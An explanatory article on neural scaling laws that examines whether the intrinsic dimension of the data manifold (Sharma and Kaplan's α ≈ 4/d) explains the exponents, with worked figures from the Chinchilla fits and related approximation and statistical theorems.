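# Can the dimension of the data explain and forecast neural scaling exponents?

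## Scaling laws, their exponents and the dimension of data

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. For text, images and speech, the error falls roughly as a power of each of these quantities. The scaling exponent, which is the exponent of that power, determines how much the error falls for a given increase in resources, and it differs from task to task. Researchers still dispute why it takes the values it does. One proposed geometric explanation is that the exponent is set by the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. For photographs, this number is far smaller than the number of pixels.

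### The formula and its terms

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's prediction error. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. D is the amount of training data, measured in tokens for text and in images for an image classifier. C, the training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For transformers, the type of network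 behind today's language models, C is about 6ND because each token requires about two operations per parameter to pass through the network and about four more to calculate the adjustments.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss of a language model as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over several possible next words, and no model can achieve a lower loss than that predictor. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the perfect predictor. The third is the loss added by training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. The last two terms sum to the reducible loss, L − E.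 A and B are the coefficients, α_N is the model-size exponent, and α_D is the data exponent.

Real numbers give a feel for the proportions. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 data points from a published graph, fitted the formula again and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

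Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On this fit, the size term is 0.082 and the data term is 0.075, for a total loss of about 1.97. More than nine tenths of that loss is irreducible, and a model ten times larger trained on the same data would still have a loss of about 1.93.

The exponents are reported to four decimal places, but Besiroglu and colleagues put a standard error of 0.02 on each. Extrapolating the curve increases the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other values of the five constants that fitted the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. Beyond the range of the data, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors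 of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75. Any theory of the exponents therefore has to be tested against uncertain values.

### What an exponent costs

If only model size N limits the loss, the reducible loss is A/N^α, and a developer must multiply N by 2^(1/α) to halve it. The same rule holds for data and compute, each with its own exponent.

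| Exponent α | Resource needed to halve the reducible loss | Share of the reducible loss that one doubling removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 29% |
| 0.35 | 7 times | 22% |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 13% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 7% |

Each further halving multiplies the required resource by the same factor, so two halvings at α = 0.1 take about a million times the resource. This factor is 2^(1/α), so when α is small, a small difference in it greatly changes the resource required. At α = 0.05, a single halving takes about a million times the resource.

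The compute exponent α_C is smaller than both the model size exponent α_N and the data exponent α_D. In the refitted formula above, halving the size term takes 7.3 times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 6.7 times the data. Since C is about 6ND, halving both takes about 49 times the compute, which corresponds to an α_C of about 0.18. In general, when the developer splits compute optimally between size and data, 1/α_C = 1/α_N + 1/α_D. These large requirements are why Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, consider the exponents very important to anyone deciding whether to scale up a model.

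Changing the coefficient of a scaling law has a different effect from changing its exponent. For example, a family of models might have a reducible loss of 1/N^0.25, with N measured in billions. One research team finds a way to halve the coefficient, which gives 0.5/N^0.25, while another finds a way to double the exponent, which gives 1/N^0.5.

| Parameters | Original | Half the coefficient | Twice the exponent |
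|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 billion | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 256 billion | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Halving the coefficient has the same effect as a sixteenfold increase in parameters, whatever the model's size. Doubling the exponent has no effect at one billion parameters, but it matches a sixteenfold increase at 16 billion and a 256-fold increase at 256 billion. On a graph with logarithmic axes, halving the coefficient moves the line down, while doubling the exponent makes it steeper.

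### How researchers found the laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published the first broad survey of scaling laws, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, in 2017. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of the same data sets, and found power laws in all four. Most earlier theory predicted data exponents of 0.5 or 1, but they measured about 0.07 for models that predict text word by word, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.31 for images.

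Hestness and colleagues found that changing the model design or the optimizer had little effect on these exponents. Switching between two standard optimizers shifted the loss of their character-level language models by about 5%, but the exponent stayed between 0.094 and 0.095. Two quite different designs of word-level model also gave nearly identical exponents. They inferred that the exponent probably depends on the problem or the data distribution, which leaves room for a theory based on the data's dimension. In their image results, the exponent also depended on how error was measured. The same classifiers had an exponent of 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when any of the top five guesses could be correct.

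They also sketched a learning curve with three stages. At first the network does no better than guessing, then its error falls as a power law, and finally the error levels off at an irreducible floor. None of their real tasks had reached the floor.

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) were the first to combine model size and data size in one formula with an irreducible constant. The formula is essentially the sum that Hoffmann's team later used, with an addition to cover the stage when a model is still guessing. They tested it on nine image and text data sets. From models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, they predicted full-scale error on two large benchmarks to within about 5%. They did not explain why the formula works.

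Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and reported exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth fortyfold changed the loss by only a few per cent. Their formulas have no irreducible term, though they noted that the curve must eventually flatten.

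Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most new compute into size. Their model Chinchilla supported this conclusion. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it did better on nearly every test. The exponents in Hoffmann's original fit were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, several times Kaplan's values.

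### The data manifold

Photographs of an object on a turntable illustrate intrinsic dimension. The Columbia Object Image Library, a standard collection, includes 72 pictures of a rubber duck, taken 5 degrees apart. Each picture has 128 by 128 pixels, so *Spherical Coordinates from Persistent Cohomology* (2022) represents it as a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. But the turntable's angle alone identifies any picture in the set, so the intrinsic dimension is one. A small turn changes the picture slightly and a full turn brings back the first one, so the points lie along a closed loop. Almost all of the remaining space corresponds to pictures that look like television static.

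That loop is a data manifold, a lower-dimensional surface that the data lie on or near within their high-dimensional space. Its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point on it, here 1. The ambient dimension, that of the surrounding space, is 16,384. Many pixels can change at once even when d is low, as they do when the duck turns, and the loop may bend through a great many pixel directions. *Transport based embeddings with topological guarantees* (2026) describes an experiment in which three straight axes were too few to represent the pictures of one turning object, even though they form a curve of dimension one. Two similar-looking views collapsed together, and the loop crossed itself.

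Adding a second object adds a dimension. *Group Invariant Spectral Embedding* (2026) sets two of the library's objects side by side in all 72 × 72 = 5,184 combinations of angles, and the pictures then lie on a two-dimensional surface shaped like the surface of a doughnut. The experiment also tilts each combined picture by a random angle. The tilt is a third way for the pictures to vary, but the method treats tilted copies of a picture as the same and recovers the two-dimensional surface. So the number of dimensions depends on which differences matter. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) take this view of neural networks in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They say the manifold depends on the task as well as the data, because a classifier needs to keep only the features that help it classify.

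Halving the spacing between markers takes twice as many markers along the duck's loop, four times as many on the two-object surface, and 2^d times as many on a manifold of dimension d. If a network uses its parameters somewhat like markers, then the factor by which the parameter count must grow to halve the loss, 2^(1/α), should rise with d in the same way. Sharma and Kaplan arrive at α ≈ 4/d. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) offers independent support for using the intrinsic dimension. It reports that the number of examples a classifier needs closely follows the intrinsic dimension of its images, while the ambient dimension made little difference.

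### Explaining an exponent and predicting one

A fair test of whether dimension explains the exponents already measured needs α from a series of training runs and, separately, d from the geometry of the data or of the network's internal representation of the data. Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that without the second measurement, the theory would be tautological for real data. Anyone could take Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 and conclude that language has about 53 dimensions, and nothing could contradict the claim. The test must also rule out rival explanations, such as the one Liu and Gore (2026) propose in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that generic features of today's language models fix the exponents and that the details of the data mostly change the coefficients, which would leave dimension with little to explain.

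Predicting an exponent before anyone trains the models is a different and harder test than extrapolation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of that model's final loss, made by fitting a power law plus a constant to runs with up to 10,000 times less compute. The exponent in that forecast came from the smaller runs, whereas a theory based on d would have to predict it for a new data set without such runs. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues wrote in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) that no existing theory had predicted these exponents quantitatively for any modern language model trained on natural text. Their own theory is based on correlations between tokens and does not use dimension. Even a correct exponent would give only the slope of the curve. Forecasting the loss of a particular model would also require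 E and the coefficients, which for now means training some models.

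## The argument that the exponent is about four divided by the dimension

Sharma and Kaplan first consider approximating a known function by cutting its domain into pieces and using a simple formula in each. Smaller pieces give smaller errors, and the number of pieces of a given size needed to cover the domain depends on its dimension. They then conjecture that trained networks do much the same with their data. The argument assumes unlimited training data, so only the model size N limits the loss.

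### Cutting a cube into cells

Take a function f that gives a number for every point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Cut the cube into smaller cubes, or cells, with sides of length s. Each direction has room for 1/s cells, so the total number is

N = s^(−d), which means that s = 1/N^(1/d).

The crudest approximation uses one constant value in each cell, so it has N parameters. Suppose f is Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness never exceeds λ. Two points in the same cell are at most s√d apart, so the constant differs from f by at most λs√d. Squaring that error and averaging over the cube gives a loss of at most λ²ds². In the worst case, the loss is therefore proportional to s², which is 1/N^(2/d), so α = 2/d.

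Linear pieces approximate f better than constant ones because they can match both its value and its slope at the centre of a cell. The remaining error comes from the curvature of f and grows with the square of the distance from the centre. If the curvature is bounded, the error is at most proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴. The loss then falls as 1/N^(4/d), so α = 4/d. A linear piece takes d + 1 parameters where a constant takes one, but this affects only the coefficient.

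The function x², for x between 0 and 1, shows the difference. Going from ten to twenty equal-width pieces cuts the mean squared error of the best piecewise constant fit by a factor of 4, from about 0.0011 to about 0.00028. It cuts the error of the best piecewise linear fit by a factor of 16, from about 0.00000056 to about 0.000000035.

Linear pieces are relevant because many neural networks compute functions made of them. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and returns positive inputs unchanged, so its graph is two straight lines meeting at a corner. The rest of a simple ReLU network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the whole network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces.

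| Dimension d | α = 4/d | Parameters needed to halve the side of every cell | Parameters needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1,024 times | 5.7 times |
| 50 | 0.08 | about 10^15 times | about 5,800 times |

Halving the side of every cell cuts the loss 16-fold in any dimension, and in two dimensions this takes only four times as many parameters. Halving the loss requires reducing the side by only 16%, but in 50 dimensions the cells must shrink by that much in every direction, which multiplies their number by 2^12.5, or about 5,800. With constant pieces, the number of cells would grow by a factor of 2^25, or about 34 million.

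The 4 in 4/d is 2 × 2, because the error falls as the square of the cell's side s and the loss is the square of the error. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a more general form. If f has smoothness β and the pieces are flexible enough to make use of it, the error is at most proportional to s^β, so a squared loss gives α = 2β/d. Constant pieces benefit from smoothness only up to β = 1, and linear pieces only up to β = 2. A function with creases at every scale has β close to 1, so linear pieces give no better an exponent than constant ones. An exponent of 0.4 could therefore come from ten dimensions with β = 2 or from five dimensions with β = 1, so inferring d from an exponent requires an assumption about smoothness.

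### Why cross-entropy gives the same exponent

Image classifiers and language models usually minimise cross-entropy, not squared error. The reducible part of that loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

Sharma and Kaplan expand the divergence in powers of the prediction errors. Let t_i be the true probability of outcome i and δ_i the error in the predicted probability. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the errors add up to zero and the terms proportional to δ_i cancel. What remains, for small errors, is

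reducible loss ≈ ½ × the sum of δ_i²/t_i over all outcomes.

For a fair coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.60 has a reducible loss of 0.0204. At 0.55, the error is half as large and the loss is 0.0050, about a quarter as large. A ReLU network computes piecewise linear scores and converts them into probabilities. Because the conversion is smooth, the errors in the probabilities are also proportional to s², so the loss is again proportional to s⁴.

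The approximation is weakest for rare outcomes, because the formula divides by t_i. Zhao and Ren prove an upper bound of this kind on the reducible loss, but only by assuming that every predicted probability stays above a fixed minimum, and the bound becomes looser as that minimum falls. This is a strong assumption for text, because a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point.

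### From the cube to the data manifold

The argument so far is textbook approximation theory, and it would give exponents that are far too small if d were the ambient dimension, the number of values in each input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so α would be about 0.0013, and halving the loss would take 2^768 times as many parameters. Measured exponents for image classifiers are hundreds of times larger.

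Sharma and Kaplan therefore replace the dimension of the cube with the intrinsic dimension of the data manifold, a step they call conjectural. They propose that a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold of dimension d and uses any additional parameters to divide that manifold into smaller regions. Yuxi Liu's explanation of the theory, *Neural Scaling Laws by Data Manifold Dimensions* (2023), splits the network's parameters accordingly, with a fixed number performing the mapping and the rest handling pieces of the manifold. If training did split them this way, the number of parameters used for the mapping would not affect the exponent, but the cell-counting argument cannot show that training does so.

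This manifold depends on the task. For a language model, it would contain only the features of the preceding text that help to predict the next token, so it may have far fewer dimensions than the space of possible passages. Sharma and Kaplan add that the manifold may depend on the network's architecture and type of unit.

This makes d hard to know in advance. It depends on the data, task and network together, so they measure it in networks they have already trained. However, the theory predicts that all models in the power-law range map the data to a manifold of the same dimension, so measuring d in one small trained network might give its value for much larger ones. This would save only a little work, since a researcher who can train one small network can usually train several and fit α directly.

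The argument also assumes that the number of useful pieces grows in proportion to N. A deep ReLU network can in principle have far more pieces than parameters, since the maximum grows exponentially with depth. However, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports numbers far below that maximum, both before and during training. Sharma and Kaplan argue that extra pieces would not help much anyway, because a network with N parameters cannot adjust more than N pieces independently.

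That counting argument is reasonable, but a single weight can describe more than one piece. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) constructs ReLU networks that store descriptions of many small cells in the digits of one weight and use further layers to decode them. The error can then fall with up to twice the usual exponent, which for β = 2 would raise α from 4/d to 8/d. To reach this limit, the depth must grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, and the weights must jump as the target function changes gradually. The paper proves that suitable weights exist but does not show that training can find them. Ordinary training adjusts weights in small steps and seems unlikely to produce such a code, so N remains a sensible estimate of the number of useful pieces.

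### The same argument for training data

Bahri and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, apply the argument to the amount of data D. Here the model is large enough to fit every training example exactly, so its errors arise between them. On a d-dimensional manifold, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest training point shrinks as 1/D^(1/d), just as the side of a cell shrinks with N. If the network accurately interpolates between training points along straight lines, the squared error falls as the fourth power of this distance, so α_D is also about 4/d. However, their theorems guarantee an exponent of only 1/d.

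Some of this gap comes from the choice of loss. A network that copies the value of the nearest training point should have an exponent of 2/d under squared error and 1/d under absolute error. Rohin Shah argued for 2/d in the Alignment Newsletter's *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws*, but withdrew the argument, unnecessarily, after a reader produced a counterexample that used absolute error.

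### Why four over d is a minimum

The cell argument sets an upper bound on the loss and therefore a lower bound on the exponent, α ≥ 4/d. The exponent can be much larger if the function is simpler than its number of inputs suggests. In the extreme case, a single linear piece reproduces a linear function of 50 variables perfectly. Liu's explanation presents 2/d and 4/d as exact rates, but its proofs establish only the upper bound on the loss.

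Sharma and Kaplan expect the exponent to equal 4/d when f is generic, meaning roughly that it varies and curves in all d directions without any special structure. *Exact asymptotics of the optimal Lp-error of asymmetric linear spline approximation* (2013) gives a precise version for two dimensions. For most smoothly curving functions, the smallest possible error with N linear pieces is of order 1/N, so the squared error is of order 1/N², which matches 4/d at d = 2. The exceptions are surfaces that nowhere curve in two directions at once, such as a corrugated roof. With long strips along the corrugations, the error before squaring falls as 1/N².

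In higher dimensions, Zhao and Ren give a matching lower limit on the error for the hardest functions of a given smoothness. However finely one divides the space into cells, some function has a small bump inside a cell that the polynomial there cannot fit. This result covers polynomial pieces on regular cells. It does not rule out the error falling faster for a neural network, or for the functions that real tasks involve.

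Sharma and Kaplan's main example of special structure is a product manifold, in which the data combine several independent parts. Suppose the inputs consist of one part with three dimensions and another with six, and the target is a function of the first part plus a function of the second. The manifold has nine dimensions, which would suggest an α of 4/9, or 0.44. But a network can devote some of its parameters to each part and add the results at the end. Its loss is then the sum of a term that falls as 1/N^(4/3) and one that falls as 1/N^(4/6). The slower term soon dominates, so α is 4/6, or 0.67. In general,

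α = 4/(the largest dimension among the parts).

Pictures of two turntable objects side by side also form a product manifold. If the target is a sum of one function of each angle, α is 4 instead of 2. But if the target depends on how the two angles combine, for example on whether the objects face each other, Sharma and Kaplan's argument no longer guarantees that a network can treat the angles separately, even though the data still form a product manifold.

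The theory sets 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, so an exponent well above 4/d is compatible with it, and only one clearly below 4/d would contradict it. This matters for language, where the later paper *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) also uses d to set a lower bound.

The inequality also makes 4/d a better guide to the worst case than to the likely one. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to approximate the functions that determine how likely particular outcomes of particle collisions are. The physics sets d at exactly 3n − 4 for n outgoing particles. For one process with four outgoing particles, d is 8 and the minimum exponent is 0.5, but the measured data exponent was 0.94. Extrapolating from a small training run with the minimum exponent gave an estimate of 560,000 examples to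 reach a target accuracy. Using the measured exponent instead gave 17,000, which proved correct.

They also found exponents below 4/d when there were only two outgoing particles. They suggest this is because these functions have sharp peaks, near which a linear piece fits badly. If so, the smoothness assumption fails for these functions, and 4/d is a minimum only when that assumption holds. The networks must also train well, because the cell argument concerns the best approximation that N pieces allow, and a badly trained network may not come close to it.

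### Other predictions

The theory predicts that the exponent changes with the loss function. If the loss is the error raised to the power p, then linear pieces give a loss proportional to s^(2p) and

α = 2p/d.

For the same data, the exponent should be 2/d for absolute error (p = 1), 4/d for squared error, and 8/d for the fourth power of the error. Comparing the measured exponents with these values tests the assumption of linear pieces while holding d fixed.

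Architecture should affect the exponent only through d. A design that only uses its parameters more efficiently lowers the coefficient, while one that finds a lower-dimensional manifold for the same task raises the exponent. The best architectures should therefore tend to have the smallest d. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), the journal version of Sharma and Kaplan's paper, leaves the direct test to future work, but it cites Kaplan's earlier finding that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language network, have similar exponents. That finding fits the prediction, but it is weak support without a measurement of d for both designs.

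The theory also explains why the power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes. Suppose that the reducible loss can fall 16-fold before something interrupts the trend. Over that range, the side of each cell halves and the number of parameters grows by a factor of 2^d, which is 16 at d = 4 and about 10^15 at d = 50. In general, log N_max should grow in proportion to d, where N_max is the largest model size at which the power law still holds. With high-dimensional data, the loss therefore falls slowly as models grow, but it keeps falling smoothly over a very wide range of sizes.

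Sharma and Kaplan's main check of this prediction adds less than it might seem to. Their artificial tasks had no noise to end the power law, so they chose an arbitrary loss of 0.006 and asked how large a network must be to reach it. If α is 4/d and the coefficients are similar, that size must grow exponentially with d.

### Why scaling might stop, and why d might look too large

Besides the floor set by the irreducible loss, Sharma and Kaplan give two reasons why power-law scaling might end. One is overfitting. As a model grows while its data set stays finite, it eventually learns patterns in its training examples that do not hold for new ones.

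Their more speculative reason is that the manifold may be shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in others. Suppose it has four wide directions and four that are a tenth as wide. While the cells are larger than the thin directions, the data look four-dimensional and α is 1. At about 10,000 cells, each cell is as narrow as the thin directions. Further progress then requires dividing the manifold in all eight directions, so the exponent drops to 0.5. Scaling would continue, but more slowly than the earlier runs suggested, and measuring d on small models would not have predicted the slowdown.

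The measured dimension can also exceed the one that governs the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan measure d from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce when it processes an input. They point out that a network might compress different parts of the data onto the manifold in different layers, so that no single layer compresses all of it. Transformers and other networks that are not built purely from ReLUs may also superimpose several manifolds in the same activations. Either effect would inflate d and push 4/d below the measured α. A simple target function or a product manifold would leave the same gap, so we cannot tell which explanation is correct from 4/d and α alone.

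## Proved error bounds and what they assume

The cell argument describes how well a network could approximate a known function, but a trained network has to estimate the function from a finite number of often noisy examples. Statisticians have proved how fast the error can fall in that case, and newer theorems extend their results to neural networks with data on a manifold. Unlike Sharma and Kaplan's conjecture, these theorems are proved, but they assume conditions that real training does not meet.

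### The classical rate

Suppose a researcher wants to recover a function f of d variables from D examples, each of which gives the value of f at a random point plus some random noise. A simple method is to cut the domain into cells of side s and average the examples in each cell. If f has smoothness β, up to a maximum of 1, the squared error from treating f as constant within a cell is at most proportional to s^(2β). Smaller cells reduce this error, but they also contain fewer examples, about D × s^d each, so less of the noise averages out. The squared error from noise is proportional to 1/(D × s^d). The best cell size makes the two errors about equal, which gives

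squared error ∝ 1/D^(2β/(2β + d)).

Fitting a polynomial in each cell extends this to values of β above 1. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that no method can improve on this rate for every function of smoothness β.

The extra 2β in the denominator comes from the noise. Kohler (2013), in *Optimal global rates of convergence for noiseless regression estimation problems*, studied the case where the researcher chooses the points and sees the exact value of f at each one. The best possible absolute error then falls as 1/D^(β/d), whereas with noise it falls as 1/D^(β/(2β + d)). This helps to explain why the argument for α_D ≈ 4/d, which has no noise in it, gives a larger exponent than the classical 4/(4 + d) at β = 2. For d = 20, the exponents are 0.20 and 0.17, so halving the error takes 32 times the data without noise and 64 times with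 it.

Text is noisy in this sense because each position in a training passage shows only one of the several tokens that could have come next, not the probabilities that the model is trained to estimate. The classical exponent therefore seems the better guide for language models.

### From the ambient dimension to the manifold

Like the cell argument, the classical rate is useful for images or text only if d can be the intrinsic dimension. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that ReLU networks can achieve the rate with d as the intrinsic dimension. If the inputs lie exactly on a smooth d-dimensional manifold and the network's size suits the amount of data, the squared error of the best-fitting network is at most proportional to 1/D^(2β/(2β + d)), apart from a factor of log³ D. The theorem covers functions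 with β above 1, and the required network size depends only weakly on the ambient dimension.

Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, obtained the same exponent for any positive β without requiring a smooth manifold. They use the Minkowski dimension, which is d if the number of boxes of side s needed to cover the data grows as 1/s^d as s shrinks. This definition works even for fractals such as the Koch curve, whose dimension is about 1.26. They proved that the squared error of the best network with N parameters falls at least as fast as 1/N^(2β/d). At β = 2 the exponent is 4/d, so Sharma and Kaplan's exponent is a proved minimum for the best possible ReLU network, though not for a trained one.

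Chen and colleagues list several older methods, including nearest-neighbour averaging, that adapt to the intrinsic dimension as neural networks do. Each proof for these methods covers only a limited range of smoothness. A data exponent that matched the formula would therefore be weak evidence about how a network works internally.

### Two theorems for transformers

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved similar results for transformers. They assume that the data manifold is compact, meaning roughly that it has finite extent and includes its edges. It must also have positive reach, which means that every point close enough to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. This rules out sharp creases and places where the manifold touches itself. They also assume that the function f has smoothness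 β of at most 1, and that the training examples are independent and give exact values of f.

Their approximation theorem states that, for any error ε, some transformer stays within ε of f everywhere on the manifold. The number of parameters it needs grows as 1/ε^(d/β), apart from logarithmic factors. The squared error therefore falls as 1/N^(2β/d), and

α_N = 2β/d.

Their statistical theorem concerns the transformer with the lowest possible training error on D examples. With a network size suited to D, its expected squared error on new inputs is at most proportional to 1/D^(2β/(2β + d)), again apart from logarithmic factors, so

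α_D = 2β/(2β + d).

The proof covers the manifold with a finite number of patches, each small enough to be nearly flat. Within each patch, the network projects the input onto a flat surface tangent to the manifold, replacing the many ambient coordinates with d local ones. It then divides this surface into overlapping cells, stores one value of f for each and blends neighbouring values where the cells overlap. Another part of the network detects which patches contain the input, and the last layers add up the outputs from those patches. Because each cell stores only a constant, the construction cannot benefit from smoothness above β = 1.

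The transformers in this proof are very different from those used in practice. Each token is a single coordinate of the input, represented by five numbers, compared with 768 in the language models that Havrilla and Liao trained for their experiments. Attention heads, the components that let tokens exchange information, serve as the cells, so the number of heads also grows as 1/ε^(d/β).

The second half of the proof deals with finite data. A class of networks that can represent more functions has more ways to fit the training examples and still be wrong elsewhere. Havrilla and Liao measure this flexibility by counting how many noticeably different networks the class contains. The logarithm of that count grows roughly in proportion to N, which leads to a bound with two terms:

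expected squared error ≤ constant × (1/N^(2β/d) + N/D), apart from logarithmic factors.

The first term is the bias, the error of the best network in the class, and the second is the variance, the error from choosing a network with limited data. When data are plentiful, the bias dominates and gives α_N. When D is limited, the best choice of N makes the two terms equal, so N grows as D^(d/(2β + d)). Substituting this into the bound gives α_D.

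The result is probably weaker than its assumptions allow. The examples contain no noise, yet the data exponent is the classical one for noisy examples. Kohler's result suggests that a better proof could reach an exponent of 2β/d, although that result applies to points the researcher chooses rather than random ones.

The two formulas also imply that α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), so the data exponent α_D should always be smaller than α_N. It is larger in Kaplan's original fit and in Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla data. This is evidence against treating both formulas as exact, but it does not refute the theorems, which give only minimum exponents.

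### Why the formulas differ

Several published formulas for the exponent give quite different values for the same dimension, mostly because they assume different degrees of smoothness.

| Formula | What it describes | Exponent at d = 20 | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/d | Model size, β = 2 | 0.20 | 32 times |
| 4/(4 + d) | Noisy data, β = 2 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 2/d | Model size, β = 1 | 0.10 | 1,024 times |
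| 2/(2 + d) | Noisy data, β = 1 | 0.09 | 2,048 times |
| 1/d | Bahri's theorems, for size or data | 0.05 | about 1 million times |

Sharma and Kaplan's exponent of 4/d is 2β/d with β = 2, but Havrilla and Liao's theorems cover only β up to 1. For text, those theorems therefore give an exponent of at most 2/d, half of Sharma and Kaplan's value.

The exponent of 1/d in the last row assumes only that the loss, the network and the target function all have limited steepness. Bahri and colleagues then argue, without proof, for an exponent of 4/d. They expand the loss at a new point in powers of its distance from the nearest training point. Because the loss is zero at the training point and never negative, the expansion starts at the second power or higher. If the network is also an accurate piecewise linear approximation, the expansion generally starts at the fourth power.

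Smoothness (β) is as important as dimension (d) in these formulas, and nobody knows its value for language. Havrilla and Liao assume β = 1 and acknowledge that a better estimate would probably improve their predictions. With d fixed at 20, raising β from 1 to 10 raises the data exponent from 0.09 to 0.5. If researchers choose β after seeing the exponent, a wide range of dimensions will fit.

### When dimension has no effect on the exponent

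Bahri and colleagues distinguish four scaling regimes, and dimension affects the exponent in only two of them. The regime depends on whether training data or model parameters are growing, and on whether the other is scarce.

| | Growing the data | Growing the model |
|---|---|---|
| The other resource is fixed and scarce | Variance-limited: exponent of 1 | Variance-limited: exponent of 1 in width |
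| The other resource is effectively unlimited | Resolution-limited: exponent proportional to 1/d | Resolution-limited: exponent proportional to 1/d |

In one case of the variance-limited regime, the network is small and the data set keeps growing. The network approaches the best solution its size allows, and its remaining distance from that solution comes from random variation in the sample. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, so if the loss changes smoothly with the network's weights, the gap in the loss also shrinks as 1/D, whatever the data look like. By a similar argument, the gap for a very wide network with a small data set shrinks as 1/width. The number of parameters, N, in a deep network grows as the square of its width, so the exponent in N is 0.5.

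An exponent of 1 is less favourable than it sounds. Doubling the data halves the gap to the lowest loss that the scarce resource permits, not the gap to the irreducible loss. A small model with unlimited data soon gets close to its own best performance and then stops improving.

In the resolution-limited regime, the growing resource is the only constraint. More parameters or more examples let the network resolve the manifold more finely, and the cell argument applies. Bahri and colleagues consider this regime closer to how people train networks in practice. The exponents they measured on image classifiers were near 1 in the variance-limited regimes and varied with the data set in the resolution-limited ones.

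When the model size N is fixed in Havrilla and Liao's bound, the second term, N/D, falls with an exponent of 1 as the data size D grows, while the first term stays constant. The exponent of 2β/(2β + d) appears only if the model grows along with the data. Someone who measures a data exponent with a model that is too small may therefore see a steep curve that then flattens, and neither slope can be used to infer the data's dimension.

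### Dimension in the eigenvalues of a kernel

Bahri and colleagues also derive the resolution-limited exponents in a linear model that they can solve exactly. The model multiplies a fixed set of features by adjustable weights and adds the results. Very wide neural networks trained with small steps behave nearly the same way. A kernel describes such a model by computing the similarity of any two inputs from their features.

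Any such kernel is a sum of patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a strength called its eigenvalue. On the loop of turntable pictures, for example, the patterns are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on around the loop. Strong patterns, which are usually the broad ones, are easy to learn, and weak ones need more data. Suppose that the eigenvalue of the i-th strongest pattern is

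λ_i = 1/i^(1 + α_K).

Roughly speaking, a model trained on D examples learns the D strongest patterns and misses the rest. Its loss is the sum of the eigenvalues of the patterns it misses, which is proportional to 1/D^(α_K). For the same reason, a model with N features and unlimited data has a loss proportional to 1/N^(α_K). The data and model-size exponents are therefore equal in this noise-free setting.

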